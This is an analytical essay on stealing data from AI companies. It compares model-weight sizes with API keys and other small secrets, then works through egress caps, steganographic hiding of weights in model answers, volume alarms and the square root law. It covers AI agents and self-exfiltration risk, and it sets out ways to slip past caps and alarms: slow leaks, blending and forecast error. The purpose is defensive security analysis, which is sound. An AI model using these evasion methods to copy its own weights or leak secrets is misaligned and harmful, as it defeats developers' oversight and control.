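# Payload size in AI exfiltration: model weights compared with credentials and other small secrets

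## What can be taken from an AI company, and how large each thing is

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of an organisation's computers. The data worth taking from an AI company varies widely in size. The weights of a leading model (the learned numbers that make it up) take up something like 5 terabytes, or 5 trillion bytes. An API key, the string of characters a program sends to show that it may use an online service, takes up about 100 bytes, so the weights are roughly 50 billion times larger.

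Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer for as long as they have the hardware, while someone with a copy of the key can do what it permits until the service cancels it. Both thefts can be serious, but they pose very different problems for network security. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, pointed out that weights are very large files compared with other secrets such as emails or source code, and discussed capping how much data the servers that run a model may upload. Such a cap might stop terabytes from leaving, but it can't stop 100 bytes, because the service has to send out more than that to serve its customers.

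### Where the terabytes come from

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Engineers call each number a parameter and the whole list the weights. Inference servers are the computers that hold the weights and produce the model's answers. The size of the weights file is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. A model with three trillion parameters takes up 3 TB at one byte each and 1.5 TB at half a byte. At two bytes, a common precision in training, it takes up 6 TB. Developers often serve models in the lower-precision formats, which save memory and usually reduce quality only slightly.

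Models with public weights allow a check on this arithmetic. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was the largest such model at its release in July 2026. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in the MXFP4 format. MXFP4 uses 4 bits per parameter plus a small scale factor shared by a block of parameters, for a total of 4.25 bits per parameter. At that rate, the weights would take up 1.49 TB. Willison (2026) put the published files at 1.56 TB, about 5% more.

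The gap probably exists because developers keep some parts of a model at higher precision. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two much smaller open models, gives enough detail to test this. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and a file of 12.8 GiB, or 13.7 GB. If every parameter took 4.25 bits, the file would be only 11.1 GB. But just over 90% of the parameters are in the compact format, and if the rest take two bytes each, the total is almost exactly the published size.

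A thief who wanted the full Kimi K3 model would need all 2.8 trillion of its parameters, even though the model uses only 104 billion of them for any one text token (a word or piece of a word that it reads or writes). Its expert layers contain 896 blocks called experts, of which 16 are active at a time, and the selection changes from one text token to the next.

Developers of closed models mostly keep their sizes secret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) refers to "multi-terabyte model weights" without giving a figure. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which covers a considerably more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, uses the same words. The wording suggests a minimum of perhaps 2 TB but doesn't indicate whether the newer model is larger.

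Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has shared parameter counts more freely. He said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. In April 2026 he spoke of two models in training, one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He didn't specify which would become Grok 5, and it was still unreleased in early December. At one byte per parameter, these models would take up 6 TB and 10 TB.

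Outside estimates rely heavily on those statements. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) assumed about 1 TB for a frontier model. A reader commented that Grok 3 and Grok 4 would already take 1.5 to 3 TB, depending on the format, and proposed a range of 1 to 10 TB. The reply to the comment largely accepted that range. Five terabytes is a round number near the middle of it, but little evidence supports it, since the parameter counts come from one chief executive and the bytes per parameter are a guess.

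This hardly affects the comparison with a key, because across the whole range the weights are 10 billion to 100 billion times the size of a key. Compression doesn't close the gap either. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reported 16- to 100-fold compression, and even at 100-fold, 5 TB would shrink to 50 GB, the size of 500 million keys.

### Adapters, code and research notes

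Some of what can be taken falls between terabytes and bytes in size. One example is the adapter, a small file of extra weights that specialises a larger model for some task. The most common kind is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The developer leaves a large grid of numbers inside the model unchanged and trains two thin strips whose product is added to it. A grid of 7,168 by 7,168 (7,168 is one of Kimi K3's internal dimensions) holds about 51 million numbers. Two strips of width 16 hold about 229,000, less than half a percent as many. Rinberg and colleagues put a typical adapter at 10 to 200 MB.

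An adapter is useless without the model it modifies, but a company may well run a public model with a private adapter, and then the adapter is the part worth stealing. A 100 MB adapter is 50,000 times smaller than 5 TB of weights and a million times larger than an API key, so conclusions about stealing weights or keys don't necessarily apply to adapters.

Source code falls in a similar range. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming tool Claude Code, around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files (Nolan, 2026). The file that exposed it was 59.8 MB, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026). The code itself was probably smaller, because this was a debugging file, which also contains data linking the source to the finished program. Thieves say they took much more from the French developer Mistral AI, about 5 GB in 450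 repositories (project folders with their histories), or 11 MB each on average, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*.

Research notes are even smaller. Rinberg and colleagues give the length of a typical Claude Opus answer to a competition mathematics problem as 1,083 text tokens, or roughly 18,000 bits. That is about 2 KB at two bytes per token, and perhaps 4 KB as ordinary characters. A page of notes is about as long. If the page describes a training method that competitors lack, it may be worth a great deal, and nobody can cancel it after it is taken.

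### Credentials and other small secrets

A credential is a small secret that proves identity or grants access. The service that grants it, called the issuer, usually sees when someone uses it and can revoke (cancel) it.

An API key identifies a customer or a program to a service and often works until someone replaces it. It is usually a random string of tens of characters, sometimes well over a hundred, and each character takes one byte.

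An access token does a similar job for a limited time or purpose. Some services issue a short random string of about 40 characters. Others issue a signed statement of who the holder is and what they may do, which can take up several hundred bytes to a couple of kilobytes.

A signing key lets its holder create digital signatures, which others can check with a matching public key. Companies sign software updates this way, and some services sign their access tokens, so a thief who steals a signing key may be able to make new tokens at will. A private key in the modern Ed25519 scheme is 32 bytes, while a 2,048-bit key in the older RSA scheme takes about 1.7 KB when saved as text.

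These lengths are based on common formats rather than a survey of what AI companies use, but any plausible correction would still leave credentials in the range of bytes to kilobytes. A credential's value has little to do with its length. For example, a 32-byte signing key may give access to more systems than a 2 KB access token.

Small secrets also include short instructions, which might tell an accomplice where to look or a second AI agent what to do next. For scale, lines in Claude Code's memory index are about 150 characters long, according to VentureBeat's report on the leaked code.

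| What leaves | Approximate size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model weights | 1 to 10 TB | Estimate in the comments on Rinberg and colleagues; Anthropic discloses only "multi-terabyte" |
| Weights of a very large open model (Kimi K3) | 1.56 TB | Willison |
| Weights of a small open model (gpt-oss-20b) | 13.7 GB | OpenAI |
| Code of a whole company division (450 Mistral repositories) | 5 GB | The thieves' account, in TechRadar |
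| Adapter | 10 to 200 MB | Rinberg and colleagues |
| Code of one large product (Claude Code) | up to 60 MB | VentureBeat |
| Page of research notes | 2 to 4 KB | Scaled from an answer length in Rinberg and colleagues |
| Access token | 40 bytes to 2 KB | Common formats |
| Signing key | 32 bytes to 2 KB | Common formats |
| One-line instruction | 150 bytes | Scaled from a line length in VentureBeat |
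| API key | 100 bytes | Common formats |

### Egress, permitted traffic and blending

Egress is data that leaves a protected network or data centre. A careful company blocks most outgoing connections from its sensitive machines, but it can't block all of them, because inference servers have to send answers to customers, and engineers and their AI agents have to fetch software, share code and call outside services. The connections a network allows for such work are called its permitted traffic.

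The volume of outgoing data varies by organization. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. They started from public counts for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, which handles a trillion text tokens a day. They took each token as two bytes and half the tokens as output, and assumed that OpenAI produces perhaps four times as much as OpenRouter. Those inputs multiply out to 4 TB, not 1 TB, so the estimate is loose even if the inputs are right. A group of about 20 people working on AI safety generated about 5 GB of egress a week through API calls and agents, or 0.7 GB a day.

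Blending means sending stolen data inside permitted traffic so that it doesn't stand out. Methods range from placing data in an ordinary-looking message to steganography, which hides data inside other data. All of them depend on normal work for cover. In the small team's traffic, a 100-byte key would be one part in seven million of a single day's egress, and a 100 MB adapter would be about a seventh of it. Five terabytes of weights would be some 7,000 times the day's total, too much to count as blending. The weights would stand out less in the output of a large AI service, which produces roughly as much data in a day or a few days of text.

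Defenders can look at more than volume. A tiny message may still go to an unusual destination or contain a string in the recognisable format of a key. Companies can inspect traffic even when the network allows it through.

### Who might send it

An outside intruder has to gain access before taking anything. Intruders vary widely in skill. Anthropic designs its protections for model weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not aim to protect against state programmes that target the company specifically, or around ten other groups with comparable resources.

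An insider is an employee or contractor who already has access. Anthropic also leaves "sophisticated insiders" out of scope. The term covers anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim that these protections would stop the people best placed to copy the weights. An insider may also not need the network to take a small secret, since they can memorize a password.

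The third actor is an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as a command line, a browser or a code repository. It is unusual because its tasks often include sending data out. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview worked extensively as an autonomous agent inside the company and occasionally received "relatively sensitive internal access", though it had no permission to manage access controls. One of the six dangers the company assessed was self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control. The company judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

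An agent can leak data without having aims of its own. After the Claude Code leak, VentureBeat warned that attackers could build malicious code repositories to trick the tool into sending out a user's data. Such an attack would rely on the agent's access and permitted network traffic.

Payload size matters to all three actors, though not equally, and it raises two practical questions for a defender. The first is whether blending can get a whole model out or only the smaller things in the table, and how much someone could accomplish with those. The second is where to put monitoring, since an alarm set to catch terabytes may never detect a stolen key, while the key's issuer may see it the first time a thief tries to use it.

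## How long model weights take to leave through a limited connection

A connection that can carry 1 TB a day needs at least five days to carry 5 TB. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed using this constraint as a defence. Ideally, the cap on uploads would be so tight that the weights could never get out, while customers still received their answers. The cap would limit even someone who had taken over every inference server, as long as they hadn't also taken over the equipment that enforces it.

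Greenblatt thought a limit on outgoing data looked fairly easy to enforce, though he said he was no security expert. He described a data centre with thick walls and a single entrance, where all outgoing data passes through a few cables. Physical splitters would send copies of the traffic to several independent monitors, and the cables would be too slow to carry a whole model quickly even if the monitors failed. The monitors would only have to count bits, which is much simpler than judging whether a message is harmless. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the software for a limit like this needs fewer than 200 lines of code, or none if the cable is slow enough. Counting bits misses information carried in the timing of messages, but Greenblatt expected that a developer could keep the amount negligible.

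### Lifetime output compared with the size of the weights

The cap can't be lower than the amount of data customers need, so the proposal depends on how a model's output compares with its size. Greenblatt predicted that the total output of a developer's best model over its lifetime would be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself.

He reasoned that a developer who expected to run a model on vastly more text than it was trained on would probably do better to spend more on training. So the text a top model processes in use should exceed its training text by no more than a factor of 10 or 100. The amount of training text depends on the model's size. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a rule for getting the most capability out of a training budget, a developer trains on about 20 text tokens per parameter.

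Together these give a ceiling of about 2,000 text tokens per parameter over the model's life. Most of these are input tokens, which the servers don't have to send out. If one in ten is output and each takes two bytes, the ceiling is 400 bytes of output per parameter, and each parameter takes up about one byte. Greenblatt thought the true ratio of output to weights could be far lower, perhaps near one. He expected the argument to work less well for cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which developers design to produce a lot of text for their size.

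Greenblatt also worked through an example for GPT-6, then two generations away. He assumed that GPT-4's weights took up 1 TB and that each generation would be ten times larger, which made GPT-6's weights 100 TB. If GPT-6 wrote a 100,000-token book for each of the world's 8 billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. At two bytes per token, that is 1,600 TB, 16 times the size of the weights. But Greenblatt hoped to compress the text to 0.1 bits per token by placing a weaker model on both sides of the connection to predict most of each answer. The books would then take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

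Greenblatt gave the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply guaranteeing that nobody could get the weights without a physical break-in. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing and restricting uploads would be a useful layer of defence, even without a guarantee. He called these his guesses at the time, after 30 to 50 hours of thinking and discussion.

### What traffic figures from 2025 and 2026 imply

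Greenblatt cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, which is roughly a quarter of a terabyte a day at two bytes per text token. Traffic has grown enormously since. A reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* collected figures for 2025, and Google has since published newer ones. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, gave Google's total for May 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported Google's API traffic (use by outside developers' software) for the third quarter.

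The companies rarely separate the text their models write from the text the models read. The reader guessed from OpenRouter's statistics that 10% of the total is output. The last column below uses that share and two bytes per text token for every row.

| Service and date | Text tokens processed | Estimated output per day |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all services, July 2025 | 1 quadrillion a month | 7 TB |
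| Google, API only, third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 2 TB |
| OpenAI, API only, October 2025 | 8.64 trillion a day | 1.7 TB |
| Google, all services, May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 21 TB |
| Google, API only, third quarter of 2026 | 32 billion a minute | 9 TB |

The reader divided Google's 7 TB a day among a guessed ten data centres, allowed for about 16-fold growth over the following eight months, and estimated that each data centre would send out 1 to 10 TB a day. Growth was much slower, and the May 2026 total is only about three times that of July 2025. At that level, ten data centres would each send out about 2 TB a day, which is still within the estimated range. The weights also take up roughly 1 to 10 TB, so the text one data centre sends out each day is probably about the same size as the weights, to within a factor of ten.

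This supports Greenblatt's premise in its loose form. At 9 TB a day, Google's API would send out around 1,700 TB in six months. That is about 330 times as much as 5 TB of weights, well within "a few orders of magnitude". The true ratio for the flagship model is lower, because Google's figure covers several models.

A guarantee needs much more than that, because lifetime output would have to be smaller than the weights. Even if compression achieved the 0.1 bits per text token that Greenblatt hopes for, six months of that API traffic would still take up about 10 TB, twice the size of the weights. The trend is also unfavourable, because API traffic seems to be growing faster than parameter counts, to judge by Musk's figures for the Grok models. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, put API traffic at 22 billion text tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and the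 autumn figure was more than four times that of the year before. The weights have also stayed far smaller than the 100 TB that Greenblatt tentatively estimated for GPT-6, though he warned that he was ignoring efficiency gains.

The strong guarantee therefore looks unachievable for a popular public model, unless compression improves greatly. It's more plausible for a model the developer uses only internally. Greenblatt suggested that researchers could work from machines next to the inference servers, so that most of what the model writes never leaves the site. The cap could then be far below the model's total output.

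### Days of protection

For a public model, a cap can still buy time. A simple measure is days of protection, the size of the weights divided by the daily cap:

days of protection = weight size ÷ daily cap

Sending 5 TB of weights through a connection capped at 1 TB a day takes five days. Rinberg and colleagues assumed 1 TB of weights and 1 TB of text a day, which gives one day. Even with a cap of 1 GB a day, a private 100 MB adapter could be gone in 2.4 hours.

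The measure describes the worst case, in which stolen data fills the whole connection and customers get nothing. One reader objected that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed that an intruder probably couldn't take over all the traffic, and suggested scaling the time, so that an intruder who can use only a tenth of the connection needs ten times as long.

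Spare capacity, by contrast, weakens the protection from a cap on outgoing traffic. Traffic varies during the day, and a developer wouldn't keep a cap for long if it turned customers away every afternoon. But setting the cap at twice the average traffic, instead of at the average, halves the minimum time needed to send the weights out. Some rate limiters ease this problem by allowing short bursts while fixing the daily total.

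The usefulness of a few days' delay depends on who is monitoring. Rinberg distinguishes thefts that finish before any human can react, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts so slow (two years, for example) that newer models would have replaced the stolen one. The cap is meant to rule out the fastest thefts so that monitoring and incident response have a chance to stop the rest. Anthropic already uses egress limits.

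### Separate caps at ten sites

A large service could cap each of its data centres separately. Suppose it sends out 10 TB a day from ten sites, each with a full copy of 5 TB of weights. Under a shared cap of 10 TB a day, an intruder at one site might be able to use the whole allowance and take the weights out in half a day. With a separate cap of 1 TB a day at each site, the same intruder would need five days.

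An intruder in all ten sites can take a different tenth of the weights, 0.5 TB, from each site and finish in half a day, as if the sites weren't capped separately. In general, an intruder in k of the ten sites needs 5/k days. Dividing the service more finely doesn't help against this kind of theft. In Rinberg's example of a very fast theft, 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, which would be 0.5 GB per server in the service above.

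Separate caps for each site help less if a break-in at one site tends to come with break-ins at the others. A tampered piece of hardware might give access to a single building, while a stolen administrator's password, or malicious code in an update that every site installs, could give access to all of them. The caps help most when a developer's sites don't share passwords, administrators and software, but running a service that way is expensive.

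Greenblatt also suggested that the developer could regularly rearrange the numbers inside a model in ways that leave its answers unchanged, so that fragments copied at different times don't fit together. Using a different arrangement at each site would, in principle, have the same effect. An intruder could still try to work out how the pieces correspond, so this makes the theft harder but doesn't add to the days of protection.

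### Hiding weights in answers to the thief's own accounts

All of these calculations assume that the intruder can send stolen data openly. A defender who inspects outgoing traffic can make that much harder, because an inference server has little reason to send anything but answers. Brown and colleagues modelled this situation with an intruder who has broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't physically remove a drive. The intruder has to hide the weights inside normal-looking answers sent to many accounts that the intruder controls.

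The number of days this takes is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

The numerator is the number of bits the thief has to send, and the denominator is the number they can hide each day. The thief succeeds only by escaping detection on all T days, so if p is the daily chance of detection, the probability of success is (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues chose values for a service and model roughly like GPT-4.

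| Symbol | Meaning | Text-only value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Days needed to send all the weights | calculated | |
| M | Size of the weights in bits, before compression | 2.88 × 10^13 | 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB |
| c | Compressed size as a fraction of the original | 1 or 1/32 | No compression, or an extreme level of it |
| E | Bits sent to each user per day | 240,000 | Ten pages of 500 words, at 48 bits per word |
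| N | Accounts the thief uses each day | 200,000 | 0.2% of 100 million daily users |
| s | Share of the output that can carry hidden data | 0.1 | Up to 5 hidden bits in a 40-bit word, rounded down |
| p | Chance of detection per day | 0.001 | Assumed |

With these values, each account can receive 24,000 hidden bits (3 KB) a day, and all 200,000 accounts together can receive 600 MB. Sending the full weights would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Sending them compressed to 1/32 of their size would take about 188 days. The test models kept some of their ability when compressed by that ratio.

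At p = 0.001, the thief has about a 0.2% chance of getting the uncompressed weights out and an 83% chance with the compressed ones. If the defender is ten times better at noticing, with p = 0.01, the chance falls to 15% for the compressed weights and practically zero for the uncompressed ones.

Images help the thief more than compression does. If each account also receives one 1.5 MB image a day, E rises from 240,000 to 12,240,000 bits, a factor of 51.

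| Daily output per account | Weights | Days needed | Success at p = 0.001 | Success at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Full size | 6,000 | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| Text | 1/32 | 188 | 83% | 15% |
| Text and one image | Full size | 118 | 89% | 31% |
| Text and one image | 1/32 | 3.7 | 99.6% | 96% |

Adding half an hour of speech a day would cut the time needed to take the full weights to about six days. These cases assume that the server holding the language model's weights can put data into the images and the sound. Brown and colleagues point out that a developer can keep the systems that produce them physically separate and allow only a narrow connection from the language model. That would slow the thief to close to the text-only rate. For a service that offers images and voice, this separation may matter as much as the cap on the outside connection.

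### Why the worst case is a day and the modelled case 16 years

Days of protection and the formula from Brown and colleagues give very different results for similar services. The text-only service sends 30 KB a day to each of its 100 million users, or 3 TB in total. A cap set at exactly that level would give 3.6 TB of weights 1.2 days of protection. But the formula assumes that the thief controls only 0.2% of the accounts and can use only a tenth of what each receives. The thief can therefore use one part in 5,000 of the total output, so taking the weights would require 5,000 times as long, or 6,000 days.

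So nearly all of the delay comes from making the thief hide rather than from the cap. If an intruder could get around the inspection and send data that doesn't have to look like answers to known accounts, the time could fall from years to little more than a day, and the cap is there for that case. Greenblatt made the related argument that an attacker could use only a small fraction of the upload volume, because faking a huge amount of traffic for months would be conspicuous and tampering with real users' answers might make them noticeably worse.

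The share s also depends on how closely the defender examines the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), an earlier paper that Rinberg worked on, studies how to detect weights hidden in a channel that carries users' data. It draws on the theory of watermarking, which means hiding a mark in text to show where it came from, because steganography can be thought of as a watermark repeated until it carries a whole message. If such checks reduced s from 0.1 to 0.001, even the compressed weights would take 51 years to send out.

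The figures also need adjusting for current models. A 5 TB model stored at one byte per parameter has 5 trillion parameters. One thirty-second of a 16-bit parameter is half a bit, so the total comes to about 310 GB. Sending that through the text-only channel takes 521 days, and the thief's chance of success at p = 0.001 is 59%. But ten pages a day was a guess at typical chatbot use around 2024, and someone who runs coding agents all day may receive many times more. If E were ten times larger, the transfer would take 52 days.

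### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is that a faster leak is more likely to be noticed. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, but they use the same p however much the thief sends each day, which overstates the benefit of speed. With 20,000 accounts instead of 200,000, the compressed weights would take 1,875 days to send and the chance of success would drop from 83% to 15%. By this calculation, a thief should always use as many accounts as possible.

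If a tenth as many accounts instead attract a tenth as much attention, p is 0.0001 for the slower theft and its chance of success is again 83%. When risk rises in proportion to speed, the chance of success depends on the total amount sent, not on the speed. If risk rises faster than that, for example because an alarm goes off above a certain volume, a slower theft is more likely to succeed. A hundredth of the daily risk for a tenth of the speed would give the slow thief a 98% chance, although after five years the model might not be worth having. The formula accounts for the effect of speed on risk only by capping N at the 0.2% limit, because Brown and colleagues assumed that the defender would easily spot anything larger.

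The value of p, the daily chance of detection, is little more than a placeholder. At 0.001, the theft has an even chance of going unnoticed for 693 days. That value seems low for someone operating 200,000 accounts every day from inside a company that expects to be attacked. At 0.01, the even chance comes at 69 days, and the model gives no basis for choosing between the two values.

The model also assumes that detection ends the theft immediately, while a real security team has to work out what is happening and cut off the right connection. A two-day delay hardly matters in a 188-day theft, but it could decide the outcome of the 3.7-day theft with images. The model also puts the thief at a disadvantage by counting anything short of the complete weights as failure. Someone caught on day 180 of 188 would already have about 96% of the compressed file, though how much of the AI model they could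 rebuild from it is a separate question.

Brown and colleagues also leave out the computing work needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers, which the defender might notice. They use single values or simple ranges for the inputs and don't estimate how likely each is. Since the inputs multiply, the errors do too. If N and s are each ten times too high, the true time is a hundred times longer.

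Neither calculation covers an intruder who never tries to take the weights. Greenblatt noted that someone who controlled the servers could run the model there, outside the developer's monitoring. He thought this considerably less bad than losing the weights, but still potentially a huge problem. The requests and answers could be very small compared with the model.

### An API key in the same formula

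A 100-byte API key is 800 bits. In the text-only case, one account can receive 24,000 hidden bits a day, so the key would use a thirtieth of one account's daily capacity and fit in about a third of a page of ordinary answers. The uncompressed weights are 36 billion times as large as the key and would need the full capacity of 200,000 accounts for 6,000 days.

Changes that make a large difference for weights barely matter for the key. With p = 0.01, the thief has a 99.97% chance of getting the key out, according to the formula. The hundredfold cut in s would stretch the theft of the compressed weights to 51 years, but the key would take three and a third days with one account, or less than a day with four. The thief doesn't need to compress the key, and an egress limit makes no difference.

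The 99.97% covers only detection as the formula describes it, where the defender's chances add up over days of suspicious activity. It doesn't cover the chance that the key is recognized by its format or by its issuer.

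## Why short secrets escape limits and alarms based on volume

Under an egress limit of 100 GB a day, exfiltrating 5 TB of weights takes 50 days. At the same rate, a 100-byte API key takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and a billion such keys could leave in a day. To delay one key for 50 days, the limit would have to be 2 bytes a day, or about one text token.

Unlike a limit, an alarm lets traffic through and alerts someone when the volume looks abnormal. The more the volume normally varies, the harder it is for the alarm to detect a small transfer.

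### What an alarm on daily volume can notice

Suppose a company sends out an average of 500 GB a day, with a standard deviation σ of 50 GB. If the daily totals follow a bell curve, about two days in three fall between 450 and 550 GB. The alarm sounds when a day's total is more than z standard deviations above the average. With z = 3, the threshold is 150 GB above the average, and ordinary traffic would exceed it about once in two years.

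If a thief sends 5 TB of weights in one day, that day's total rises by 100 standard deviations, which is impossible to miss. A 100-byte key is about two-thirds of a billionth of the alarm's margin of three standard deviations, or 150 GB. Making the alarm more sensitive doesn't help much, because a key would reach three standard deviations only if the standard deviation were about 33 bytes.

Quieter networks have the same problem. The AI safety team described earlier sends out 0.7 GB a day. If its σ were a tenth of that, the alarm would sound at 210 MB above average. The key would take up only one two-millionth of that margin, and even a 100 MB adapter could leave in a day without setting off the alarm.

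A thief can also get the weights past a daily alarm by spreading out the transfer, since 5 TB over 34 days is less than 150 GB a day. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists groups that keep their transfers small to avoid threshold alerts. The natural defence is to add up the traffic over a longer period.

### Adding up a slow leak

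Over n days, a leak adds some total amount X to the outgoing traffic. Ordinary variation adds up more slowly, because busy days and quiet days partly cancel out. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of an n-day total is σ√n. An alarm on that total therefore sounds at zσ√n above the expected amount, and it catches the leak if

X > zσ√n, or equivalently n < (X / zσ)²

For 5 TB, X / zσ is 5,000 GB divided by 150 GB, or 33.3. Its square, 1,111, is the time limit in days, so the count reveals the theft unless the thief spreads it over more than about three years. If the thief first shrinks the weights sixteenfold, to 312.5 GB, the limit becomes 256 times shorter, just over four days, because the ratio is squared.

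| What leaves | Size | Multiple of the 150 GB margin | Longest theft the count catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier weights | 5 TB | 33 | 1,111 days |
| Kimi K3 weights | 1.56 TB | 10 | 108 days |
| Frontier weights, 16 times smaller | 312.5 GB | 2.1 | 4.3 days |
| Frontier weights, 100 times smaller | 50 GB | 0.33 | None |
| Adapter | 100 MB | 0.0007 | None |
| API key | 100 bytes | 0.0000000007 | None |

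A transfer below 150 GB doesn't trigger the alarm even if it all leaves in a single day, and a slower transfer is harder to detect. This kind of alarm is therefore useful against the theft of a large model, but not of an adapter or a key.

The limits in the last column also favor the defender, because a theft that lasts exactly that long has only an even chance of setting off the alarm. The alarm would have a 99.9% chance of catching the 5 TB theft only if the theft finished within 278 days.

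The alarm may also come late. If the thief sends 5 TB evenly over a year, the running total typically crosses the threshold around day 120, when a third of the weights have already been stolen. A defender who doesn't know when the leak began has to check many possible starting dates, and must either accept more false alarms or set a higher threshold.

### What happens when normal traffic changes

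The derivation assumes that each day's variation is independent of the last and that the defender knows the normal average, which is constant. Neither assumption is quite true of a real service.

Busy days tend to come in runs, for example after a product launch. If half of each day's deviation from the average carries over to the next day, the variance of a long total roughly triples, which reduces the 1,111 days to about 370.

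Growth in traffic is a bigger problem. Google's API traffic more than quadrupled in a year, according to the earlier figures. If the example company's traffic grew steadily at a rate that quadrupled it each year, a running count based on its old average would trigger the alarm after about 29 days, even with no theft.

The defender therefore has to forecast the growth, but errors in the forecast accumulate too. Suppose the forecast could be wrong by 1%, or 5 GB a day. To avoid false alarms, the defender has to raise the n-day threshold by 5n GB, so the condition becomes

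X > 150√n + 5n

with X in gigabytes. The 5 TB theft now escapes if it lasts more than 400 days, instead of 1,111. A thief who takes less than 5 GB a day can continue indefinitely, because the allowance for error grows faster than the leak.

Recalculating the average from recent traffic doesn't solve this, because a 30-day moving average absorbs a steady leak within 30 days. A defender would do better to predict the volume from something the thief doesn't control, such as the number of text tokens billed to customers, and compare the prediction with actual traffic. This could make σ much smaller, which would help detect stolen weights, but not small enough to detect a 33-byte secret.

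### The square root law

The same condition determines how much someone can send without setting off the alarm. In the original example, with a stable baseline, that amount is 150 GB in one day, 1.5 TB in 100 days and 15 TB in 10,000 days, so it grows only tenfold when the time grows a hundredfold.

Steganography researchers call this pattern the square root law. The amount of data someone can safely hide grows with the square root of the size of the cover, which is the ordinary data used to hide it. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), a cover four times as large can hold only twice as much hidden data at the same risk of detection.

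*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives a simple version of the theorem. The cover consists of n independent random bits, and hiding a message of size m slightly changes their statistics. As n grows, some detector becomes arbitrarily accurate if m grows faster than √n, but every detector becomes arbitrarily inaccurate if m grows more slowly.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for a somewhat more realistic cover, in which each element can depend on the one before it. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested the law experimentally, using four detection methods on a range of message and cover sizes, and found close agreement. In *The square root law of steganography*, Ker (2017) still considered the law a robust rule of thumb.

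The law also applies to network traffic. In *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019) studied how many extra packets (the small units in which networks carry data) someone could add to a stream without detection. They assumed a watcher who can't read the packets or tell who sent them, but knows the stream's normal timing pattern. In a stream of N packets, the sender can safely add on the order of √N. Above that, the watcher can catch the sender by comparing the packet count with the expected number, the same test as the running count above.

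In one simple model, a stream that averages a million packets has a standard deviation of 1,000 packets. An API key fits in a single packet, so sending one adds only a thousandth of a standard deviation, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation in volume.

The law is encouraging for anyone protecting weights, because the share of traffic that a thief can safely use shrinks as the theft continues. It matters little for a key, which is so small that the thief can finish quickly. The law also gives only proportions, not the constant needed to calculate how many bytes a thief could safely leak from a particular service. Ker noted that finding this constant for real data is possible in principle but computationally hard.

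### When hidden data can grow in proportion to traffic

The square root law isn't universal. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because in some models the amount of hidden data can grow in direct proportion to the size of the cover.

This happens when the sender can match the statistics of ordinary data exactly. Ker questioned whether anyone could realistically know those statistics, and the 2009 proof for Markov covers starts from the view that perfect hiding is unlikely to be possible in complex data such as digital media. That is less reassuring when the data is a language model's answers, because the inference server calculates a probability for each possible next token. An intruder who controls the server may therefore know the statistics of normal output much better than anyone knows those of photographs.

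The transfer-time formula in the previous section fits this more pessimistic case, because in that formula the thief can use the same share of every answer however long the theft lasts. Under the square root law, that share would have to fall over time.

The law can also fail when the watcher does not know exactly what is normal. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) analyses one such case, in which a separate source of interference leaves the watcher unsure how much noise to expect. The 1% forecast error above has the same effect, since it lets the thief send up to 5 GB a day for as long as the error persists.

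### The confinement problem and the Orange Book

Computer scientists studied leaks too small to notice long before anyone had model weights to protect. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to another party's program. He used "the confinement problem" to mean the problem of making sure the program can't pass that data to the program's owner. He observed that a program that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

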